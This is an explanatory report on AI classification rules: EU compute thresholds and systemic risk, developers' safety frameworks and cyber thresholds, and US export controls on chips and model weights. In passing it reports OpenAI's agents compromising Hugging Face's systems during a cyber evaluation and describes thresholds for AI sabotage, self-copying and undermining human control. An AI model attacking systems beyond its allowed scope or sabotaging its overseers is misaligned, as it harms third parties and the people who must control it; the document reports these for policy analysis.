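Most of the estimates are uncertain because developers don't publish the figures needed for the calculation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers of the most capable systems increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes. Epoch AI rated only nine of its 33 entries as high-precision, and listed another 22 models that it thought were below 10^25 but could not be confident about.

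When the inputs are missing, Epoch often estimates training compute from benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute is known. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. An outside observer relying on that estimate would have wrongly placed the model above the EU's threshold. The AI Office should have more accurate figures, since providers must report their compute to it to two significant figures, but the public doesn't see those reports.

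Epoch AI also projected how many notable models (state-of-the-art, widely used, highly cited or otherwise significant ones) would exceed 10^26:

| Scenario | Largest computing cluster in 2030 | Notable models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment levels off | $30 billion | 61 |
| Median: current trends continue | $200 billion | 235 |
| Aggressive: AI proves very profitable and more developers compete | $1 trillion | 528 |

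The median scenario projected about ten models above the threshold by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027, but only three were on record in May 2026. Stanford HAI found that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, which may explain part of the gap. Secrecy probably explains much of the rest, so the low count is weak evidence that the projection was wrong.

The projections leave out models that never become public and count variants built on the same training run as one model. A regulator that counted each variant separately would have more models to supervise.

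Maldonado objects that a compute threshold meant for a handful of models will soon cover a couple of hundred. That would matter most for duties that apply to each model, such as California's transparency reports. The duty to have a safety framework applies to each large developer, and a company with ten frontier models can use one framework for all of them. Officials might therefore have far fewer frameworks to read than models, even if the threshold covers 235 models.

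### Does high capability amount to systemic risk?

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it means the danger that a whole system will break down, as when a run on one bank can bring down others. Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines it differently, as a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the companies and products that depend on those models.

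Lawyers disagree about whether a model with high-impact capabilities automatically meets this definition. Article 51 suggests that it does, because it lists those capabilities as enough for classification. However, *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues that these capabilities are necessary but that the model must also present a risk that fits the definition in Article 3(65). Otherwise, the paper argues, a model with near-perfect safeguards would have "systemic risk" merely because it was among the most advanced.

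The European Commission classifies a model as posing systemic risk as soon as it has high-impact capabilities. A provider may argue that such a model poses no systemic risk, but the Commission won't accept safeguards as the reason. In its view, a model with safeguards still poses risks, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing.

The Act's wording gives Hacker and colleagues some support. Article 52(2) lets a provider show that a model that meets the capability condition presents no systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics". That exception would have little purpose if capability alone settled the question. In practice, though, the Commission's approach leaves the provider of a leading model with few arguments. If the provider can't deny the model's capabilities or rely on its safeguards, it's hard to see what other evidence it could offer.

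A second dispute is about the word "specific". Hacker and colleagues conclude that it is best read as referring to the level of risk, so help with biological weapons counts if the newest models make an attack significantly more likely or more severe than older ones do. If the word covered only types of risk unique to the most advanced models, almost nothing would qualify, since older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a broader definition, but think the current text doesn't allow it.

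This reading excludes some widespread harms. Suppose thousands of employers use ranking software that is built on the same older model and consistently scores women lower. If the newest models discriminate about as much, the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities and so is not systemic under the Act, however many women lose interviews. The high-risk rules for hiring software would still apply to each product, but they don't make anyone responsible for the combined effect.

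A model could also lose the label because competitors released better ones, even if just as many people still used it. "High-impact" means comparable to the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to rise. Hacker and colleagues propose defining systemic risk separately from the test that decides which models are subject to extra duties. Lawmakers could then limit those duties to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, or to companies above a certain size, without implying that other models are safe.

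### "Systemic risk" in the Digital Services Act

The EU also uses the phrase "systemic risk" in its Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The Act's systemic-risk duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The Act doesn't define the phrase, but it requires these companies to assess four groups of risks: the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to public debate, elections and public security; and harm related to gender-based violence, public health and minors.

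A service can therefore be subject to systemic-risk rules when the model inside it is not, or vice versa. Suppose a social network with 60 million European users adds a chatbot based on a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations. The network must assess systemic risks under the Digital Services Act, but the model falls below the AI Act's compute threshold. Conversely, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations and sold only to a few hundred engineering firms would have systemic risk under the AI Act, but the Digital Services Act's platform rules would not apply to it.

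Hacker and colleagues think the Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better, partly because it isn't limited to the most advanced technology and doesn't require an effect on the market. Counting users also measures more directly how many people a failure could reach. But a company can't count users before launch, so a threshold based only on users would apply too late to a model that could help someone build a weapon on the day of its release.

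The AI Act and the Digital Services Act both apply when a large platform builds a general-purpose model into its service. Recital 118 of the AI Act suggests presuming that a platform that manages the model's risks under the Digital Services Act has met the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant risks emerge that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover. Hacker and colleagues argue that this can work only if the platform assesses how the model and the platform make each other's risks worse. For example, a chatbot could generate sexual images of real people, which the platform would then distribute quickly. Assessing only the chatbot, or only how posts spread, could miss part of that risk.

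## How do developers classify their own models by capability?

The leading AI developers also classify their models by testing them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Each developer publishes its categories in a safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, developers promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025.

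### From a risk area to a safeguard

The developer first chooses which kinds of harm to track and sets a capability threshold for each. It then tests the model, and someone judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the developer applies the safeguards it promised for that level.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each area, a model is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. High models need sufficient safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development because they could cause harm before release.

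Developers mostly describe their capability thresholds in words, so test scores rarely settle whether a model has crossed one, and someone has to decide whether the results match the description. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Accounts differ on who does the underlying work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, writes that the Financial Times reported the preparedness team's disbanding in July, while OpenAI says the team remains.

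Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. They share it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors. The board and the trust must approve the decision only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. At both companies, the people who classify a model also have a commercial interest in releasing it.

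### What each developer counts as dangerous

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The version that took effect on July 8 has four thresholds, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists able to develop new weapons, with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19.

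The third threshold concerns sabotage by the AI itself. It applies to systems that an organization relies on heavily and trusts with sensitive assets, if they could plausibly do something that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Whether a model crosses this threshold depends partly on how it is used. A model that helps train its successors inside an AI company could cross it, while the same model answering customer complaints might not.

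The fourth threshold is for models that automate research, and for now Anthropic applies it only to AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress runs at double its normal rate, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much compute and their algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, they would make two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

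OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement requires either a superhuman research agent or a speedup, sustained for several months, that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. A laboratory whose progress had tripled could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold without reaching OpenAI's.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Its September 2025 framework covers weapons, cyber attack, AI research, AI systems that undermine human control, and, for the first time, harmful manipulation. Five months earlier, OpenAI had stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). OpenAI said persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi found this unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, noting that OpenAI's earlier Critical threshold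 had described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Google DeepMind could now give an exceptionally persuasive model a label that OpenAI would not.

Meta and xAI each used a different test in their 2025 frameworks. Meta asked whether a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario. If so, Meta would stop developing it. If the model gave significant help but not enough to enable the scenario, Meta would keep it in-house. xAI measured how its models behaved with their safeguards on, and aimed for them to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions. A very capable model with good filters could pass xAI's test and still cross one of OpenAI's thresholds.

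### The cyber thresholds compared

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, by Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), compares three developers on cyber thresholds, and two of the three have one.

| Developer and level | Threshold for cyber attack | What it depends on | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | What the model can do | Safeguards before release |
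| OpenAI, Critical | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal | What the model can do | Safeguards during development and before release |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Added expected harm, compared with a world without generative AI | Stronger security for the weights, and a reasoned safety argument before general release |
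| Anthropic | None | Not applicable | Nothing specific to cyber attack |

Anthropic's 2025 policy named cyber attack as a possible serious risk but left the threshold undecided. Anterola and colleagues report that the February 2026 rewrite dropped the category. Consistent with this, none of the four thresholds in the July version concerns cyber attack, and the change log records no attempt to restore one. Anthropic still tests for cyber abilities and can restrict hacking through its usage policy, but it has no published level of cyber ability at which it must strengthen its safeguards. This applies to all its models, including Mythos and Fable, which the US government restricted in June 2026.

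Suppose a tester finds that a model can break into a well-defended corporate network from start to finish without help. That result fits OpenAI's description of High almost word for word. Google DeepMind's assessors would also have to estimate how much more damage attackers could do with the model than without any generative AI. If ransomware gangs already break into more companies than they have time to extort, faster break-ins might add little. Anthropic could publish the same result in a risk report, but the model would not have crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds.

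Anterola and colleagues agree that a result can meet OpenAI's High threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's. But they think the two thresholds describe roughly the same harm, and that the developers could agree on a common threshold for it by converting both into expected harm. Neither of the other companies has an equivalent to OpenAI's Critical level.

An assessment of added harm requires estimates of how many criminals would use a model and how quickly their targets would improve their defenses. A laboratory can test what the model does to a practice network, but it can't test either of those. A capability threshold doesn't require these estimates, so it may apply to a model that adds very little harm in practice.

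In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, another leading coding model, the same month, but gave it no comparable label because Anthropic had no cyber threshold. In 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an "alert threshold" for cyber attack, which the company sets below its Critical Capability Level to give itself time to prepare. Google DeepMind judged that the model had not reached the Critical Capability Level.

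### Labels applied as a precaution

Tests do not always show whether a model has crossed a threshold. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had rated the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reached its conclusion about Astra after a few days of tests and immediately tightened its security. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements.

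OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that its expanded monitoring used roughly 20% as much computation as the workloads being monitored, and that a significant number of workloads were still on hold on August 18. Besides this precaution, an incident in which OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's systems during a cyber evaluation contributed to the delay. Astra was not involved in that incident.

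OpenAI confirmed the label on September 1. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) shows how much judgment this took. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better than Sol on this test, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

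The Critical threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and the published examples are a browser and an operating system. These examples are strong evidence because attackers highly value flaws in such software. OpenAI still had to infer that Astra could do the same to many other systems, and another company could have asked for more examples first.

Two days later, OpenAI released the model with the safeguards described in its *Safety overview* (2026). A Critical label therefore places conditions on release but doesn't ban it. The label also doesn't measure the risk that remains after the safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra was harder to misuse than Sol despite its higher capability label, refusing 91.5% of requests compared with Sol's 59%.

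Anthropic faced similar uncertainty in February 2026 but reached the opposite conclusion, determining that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research as the policy then defined it. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which was close to what a positive finding would have required. The two companies therefore acted more alike than their classifications suggest.

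Anthropic has used precautionary labels too. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with its stronger "ASL-3" protections before establishing whether the model needed them. Such labels are sensible when a missed threshold would do more harm than an unnecessary safeguard. They also make public records harder to interpret, because "treated as High" can mean that a model demonstrated an ability or only that nobody could rule it out.

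### How specific are the commitments?

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the French nonprofit SaferAI graded all twelve published frameworks against the same 65 weighted criteria, which they took from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives each company a score on each criterion, 780 scores in all, with quotations from the framework and the reasoning behind each score.

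Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so existing practices could close much of the shortfall. The gap between the median and the combined best practices was widest for governance, at 20% versus 75%. Most companies documented no dedicated executive risk officer.

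The results on thresholds matter most for classification. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many frameworks used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, and most used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development. Readers of these frameworks can't predict what a company will do when its model crosses a threshold.

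Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they graded documents, so a careful company that writes little down would score badly. They also checked only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and the scoring involved subjective judgment. Their standard is demanding, since aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their methods. It comes from earlier work led by one of the study's authors, and a different list of criteria could change the ranking. The finding about vague language would be less likely to change, because anyone can check the quotations. Anthropic's score is out of date because it applies to a policy that the company replaced two months later.

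### Should developers be able to move their thresholds?

Anthropic's main argument for flexibility is that the science of testing is immature. Its first policy, in 2023, required stronger safeguards if a model could copy itself and survive without human help. A year later, Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had specified, did not justify stronger safeguards, and made it a reason for further tests instead. It also stopped fixing its tests in advance, because a fixed test can miss a new danger or signal danger too early. Testing every three months took time that staff could have spent improving the tests, so Anthropic extended the interval to six months.

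Anthropic bases the 2026 rewrite on a different argument, that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may end up less safe. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and won't commit to following those recommendations if other developers don't.

Critics can describe the same history as a retreat. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still generally permitted deployment only if a model was well below the thresholds or had the required safeguards, though it allowed interim measures. The current policy requires a delay in two situations, both involving models that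 can automate AI research. One is when Anthropic is clearly ahead and lacks a strong argument that it has contained the risk. The other is when all its competitors have strong safety measures and Anthropic has not yet matched them. The policy doesn't require a delay in a close race against a careless competitor, though Anthropic says it might pause even then.

OpenAI has received similar criticism. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the 2025 version clearer than its predecessor but not "much of a commitment", because its sections on safeguards did not specify how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework again. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in late September, said the company was still working on a framework to codify its newer training practices.

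Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. They argue that outsiders can't tell honest adaptation from backsliding unless a company publishes its changes and its reasons. Anthropic publishes both. In July 2026, for example, it specified that a model would not cross the AI research threshold if automation merely offset a slowdown from other causes. If a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress but automated research kept it constant, that would not count, because Anthropic wants the threshold to capture runaway acceleration. Readers can assess that reasoning, but only the board, in consultation with the trust, has to approve the change.

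The case for flexibility is strongest for tests, which go out of date, and much weaker for what a company does once a model has crossed a threshold. New evidence about measurement doesn't justify dropping a promise to pause, and Anthropic had to rely on the argument about competitors to justify doing so.

### What changes when the law requires a framework

California's SB 53 makes a large developer's framework enforceable, but no official has to approve the thresholds the developer chooses. The developer can also change them, but must publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

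In the EU, developers of models with systemic risk can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice and giving the AI Office a framework. The code leaves them less freedom than SB 53 does. It names four risks that every signatory to its safety chapter must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber attack and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also define measurable risk levels, but they decide where to set them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, so each must assess a risk for which its own framework has no threshold (manipulation for OpenAI, cyber attack for Anthropic).

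Both companies have responded by writing separate documents for regulators. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices meet the Californian and European requirements, but it still bases its internal decisions on the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic handles legal definitions in separate compliance documents because its own policy uses "catastrophic risk" in a looser sense than SB 53.

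An autonomous cyberattack that destroyed $5 billion of property would be well above the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53 but far below the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A developer could therefore correctly conclude that a model poses a catastrophic risk under SB 53 even if the model reaches no threshold in the developer's own framework.

Fines for broken promises also give developers a reason to promise less. A company that writes "we will pause" can be penalized if it carries on, but it is very hard to prove that a company broke a promise that "we may consider pausing". The EU's demand for measurable levels limits such vague wording somewhat, but a developer can still set a level so high that its models are unlikely to reach it soon.

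## What do export controls classify?

US export controls classify AI chips by speed, but whether a sale needs a license also depends on the chip's destination, its buyer and its intended use. An American company can send an advanced chip to a French bank without asking the government, but it needs a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send the same chip to the Paris subsidiary of a Chinese bank. These rules apply earlier than the others, because a developer needs chips before it has a model to test or a product to sell.

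### When a sale needs a license

The exporter first looks up the item's Export Control Classification Number on a list that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains. Advanced AI chips are 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment. General-purpose computers that contain even one such chip are 4A090. BIS declined to exempt single-chip computers in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), because companies could then get around the chip rules by building chips into larger machines. A DNA sequencer with the same chip inside isn't covered by 4A090, because it isn't a general-purpose computer.

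Each control number comes with a list of country groups. Group D:5 contains the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) names several others. BIS considers where the buyer and its ultimate parent company are headquartered as well as where the chips are delivered, which is why the Chinese bank's Paris subsidiary needs a license. A sale can also need a license because of how the buyer plans to use the chips, even if the chip, the country and the buyer would not otherwise require one.

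If a license is necessary, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts applications again, reviewing some case by case and others with a presumption of denial. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, January 2026) moved some sales to China from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The table shows how that rule and another from November 2026 apply to several recipients of Nvidia's H200, one of the chips the January rule covers.

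| Recipient of an H200 | Result |
|---|---|
| A French company, for its own use | No license |
| A Chinese company's subsidiary in Paris | License, with a presumption of denial |
| A Chinese company in Shanghai, shipped from the United States | License, reviewed case by case if the exporter meets the conditions |
| The same company in Shanghai, shipped from another country | License, with a presumption of denial |
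| A Malaysian company in Malaysia | License |
| An American company's data center in Malaysia | No license, but the exporter must file reports |
| A French data center that will rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company | License, reviewed case by case |

A Chinese company may therefore have a better chance of getting an H200 delivered to Shanghai than to its own office in Paris. The January rule's conditions explain part of this. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips before they leave the United States, and chips already in another country can't meet that requirement. But chips going from California to Paris could, so the stricter treatment of the Paris office must have some other basis.

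Several of the other conditions don't depend on the chip's capabilities. The exporter must certify that the exports won't delay American customers' orders, and that shipments to China and Macau won't exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. Two identical chips could therefore be treated differently because one manufacturer had sold more of them in the United States.

### Total processing performance

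BIS measures a chip's speed as total processing performance (TPP). The number is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. It works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but 1,979 × 8 gives almost the same result, 15,832. TPP multiplies speed by bit length so that a chip doesn't look twice as powerful when its user switches to shorter, less precise numbers. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under 3A090, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that.

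The first version of the rule, in October 2022, used a similar measure called "bits × TOPS". Companies complained that the industry had no agreed definition of an "operation", and BIS conceded this when it introduced TPP a year later.

TPP doesn't measure everything that makes a chip useful for AI. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but much faster memory, which helps a great deal in running large models. The January 2026 rule therefore limits both TPP (below 21,000) and memory bandwidth (below 6,500 gigabytes a second).

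TPP still has a big advantage over training compute because an outsider, such as a laboratory, can check it by measuring the chip. BIS also relies on chip factories to classify chips they did not design. A factory must presume that an advanced chip from a designer without BIS approval is a controlled data-center chip, unless it can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the November rule narrowed the ways a factory can overcome this presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

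### 4E091, the control number for model weights

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has given model weights their own control number only once. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with many countries given an allocation of computing power measured in total processing performance (TPP). It also created control number 4E091 for the weights of certain advanced models. The E stands for technology, which in export law means technical information, so BIS was treating weights rather like a blueprint.

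4E091 applied to the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. California later adopted the same figure. Another part of the rule, reproduced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, extended the control to some weights produced outside the United States.

According to the forum post *The Open Weight Paradox*, the threshold was about double the training compute of the most advanced models at the time. If so, 4E091 covered no existing model on the day BIS published it. Developers would probably have exceeded the threshold within months, but they never had to apply for a license. Exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until May 15, 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That same month, the Trump administration announced that it would not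 enforce the rule.

The rule nevertheless stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, which created uncertainty about chips as well as models. Companies could not be sure whether the parts that restated older guidance still applied, including one on chips for Chinese companies' operations outside China. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that in 2026 the Commerce Department issued guidance saying it would enforce the license requirement for those sales. By then about a year had passed, and it was unclear how many chips had shipped. The guidance didn't require data centers to stop using them.

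BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026 and deleted 4E091, the control number specific to model weights. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable shows that the government can restrict a particular model without such a number.

4E091 would have used the same training-compute threshold as California's law. California requires a frontier developer to publish information about its model, whereas 4E091 would have restricted where the developer could send the model's weights. Published weights would have been exempt, so a developer that released its weights to everyone would have avoided the export control but remained a frontier developer under California's law.

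### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could usually rent remote access to chips it could not buy. BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network is not an export, because the provider transfers no chip or software. The law firm Wiley gives this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) and judges that the new rule narrows the old position without completely overturning it. BIS still regulates the movement of chips, but the license now depends on who will use them remotely.

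The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. An exporter needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a Group D:5 country. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. About 760 H100s would reach that threshold.

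The rule applies wherever the data center is, in Norway as much as in Malaysia. An operator can't stay under the limit by dividing the chips among several buildings because, as Morrison Foerster explains, BIS counts "linked" data centers together. These are sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole.

The classification can also change after the sale. Suppose a Norwegian operator buys 5,000 H100s for European customers, and two years later rents 1,000 of them to a company in Beijing. The operator then needs a license, even though the chips have not moved. Operators that already had such customers have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get one. Morrison Foerster adds that BIS makes "contestable" claims about whether some earlier arrangements of this kind were legal, so operators may also have to worry about past rentals.

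A separate part of the rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. Stan (2026) says in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that these reports must be monthly. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or further license requirements. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list of five after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

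The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security administers, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

### The exemption for recommender systems

The data-center license requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers or choose posts for social media users, because, according to BIS, they "do not pose the same national security threat." This exemption is based on how a system is used, like categories in the EU AI Act, even though the rule is about hardware.

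Suppose a Chinese retailer rents 2,000 H100s from the Norwegian operator. This part of the rule requires no license if the retailer only uses the chips to recommend shoes to customers, but the operator needs one if the retailer also starts training a large language model on them. Measuring the chips would not distinguish these cases, because the hardware is the same. The operator would have to find out what the retailer is running, which the retailer may prefer to keep private. This part of the rule therefore loses the advantage of a measure that outsiders can check.

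The exemption also depends on which harms BIS considers. It is worried about weapons, espionage and cyberattacks, rather than the effects on elections and minors that the EU's Digital Services Act covers.

### Converting the limit into training compute

The limit of 12,000,000 TPP is a speed, while the EU and American state thresholds for models are totals. To compare them, first divide by the bit length. At 16 bits:

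12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations a second = 7.5 × 10^17 a second

If the chips achieve 40% of their peak speed, that falls to 3 × 10^17 operations a second. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, a data center at the limit would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

| Total training compute | Time needed at the limit |
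|---|---|
| 3.3 × 10^24 (DeepSeek-V3) | 127 days |
| 10^25 (EU threshold for systemic risk) | 386 days |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1 405B) | About 4 years |
| 10^26 (California, New York and Illinois) | About 10.6 years |

The table gives no single equivalent for 12,000,000 TPP because the total computation depends on how long the chips run, and the November rule sets no duration. A Chinese company that stayed under the limit for 13 months could train a model with systemic risk under EU law, and the rental would not require a license. If the company rented twice as much for one week, its supplier would need a license, although the week's computation would be far below the EU threshold.

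Regulators could match a TPP limit to a threshold in training operations only by choosing how long a training run lasts. If they chose 90 days, the limit corresponding to 10^25 operations would be about 51 million TPP, more than four times the current American limit, and the limit for 10^26 would be about 514 million. The American limit is strict by that standard. If they chose two years, it would be too loose to keep a customer below 10^25 operations.

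The conversion also depends on the bit length of the numbers used in training. An 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one toward TPP, but each counts as one operation under the laws on models. If a developer trained entirely with 8-bit numbers at the same utilization, the data center could reach 10^25 operations in about 193 days instead of 386. Developers have been moving toward shorter numbers, so the same TPP limit may permit increasing amounts of training compute as measured under those laws.

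Even with an agreed duration and bit length, the schemes would count different things. The EU counts the computation behind one model, wherever it took place, while BIS counts the capacity available at a single site or at linked sites. Two data centers that only exchange finished files might not count as linked. BIS is concerned with running models as well as training them. A Chinese company that rented 1,000 H100s only to answer customers' questions would exceed the American limit without adding to any model's training compute.

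The limit is still reasonable, because BIS wants to know about large concentrations of computing power before anyone uses them, and a data center operator can observe speed when signing a contract. But an official in Brussels can't treat an American license as evidence that a model has systemic risk, or the lack of one as evidence that a model is small.

### Published weights

Llama 3.1 405B is well above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, yet a company in Beijing can download it without a US license. The export regulations generally do not apply to technology or software that its owner has published, meaning made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. 4E091 expressly excluded published weights, and *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that exemptions like this made the control largely symbolic. That is too harsh in one respect, because a government can still prevent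 the transfer of unpublished weights but not published ones, so the control at least applied where a license could make a difference.

Model weights that people can download are not always exempt from export controls. If the developer forbids people to share them, the weights may not count as "published" in the legal sense. The chip rules also indirectly affect the use of downloadable models, because a company can download a very large model for free and still need a lot of controlled hardware to run it for millions of users.

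People who want tighter rules argue that developers lose control of a model once they release its weights. According to NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, anyone with the weights can remove the model's safeguards through further training and then distribute the result. The developer can't withdraw access or see who is using the model. NTIA acknowledges that users can get around some safeguards in closed models too, but finds that open models have far fewer such safeguards.

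Encryption software also offers a precedent for treating software differently from other information. The export regulations control it for what it does rather than for any information it contains, much as they control equipment. BIS could classify weights in the same way. The precedent is limited, because the regulations no longer control most encryption source code once it is public.

Opponents argue that wide use of American models benefits the United States. The Cato Institute's *Public Comment re Bureau of Industry and Security Framework for Artificial Intelligence* says that companies need users around the world to collect the data that improves their models, and cites DeepSeek's success as evidence that the American lead is not secure. The data argument is much stronger for hosted models than for published weights. A developer learns little from people who run its model on their own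 computers, which is what NTIA is worried about.

Other claimed benefits fit open models better. ComplexDiscovery summarizes a 2023 Stanford brief, led by Rishi Bommasani, that credits open models with limiting market concentration and speeding up innovation. An American export control also would not restrict weights that a Chinese company publishes, so foreign users could choose DeepSeek's models over Meta's.

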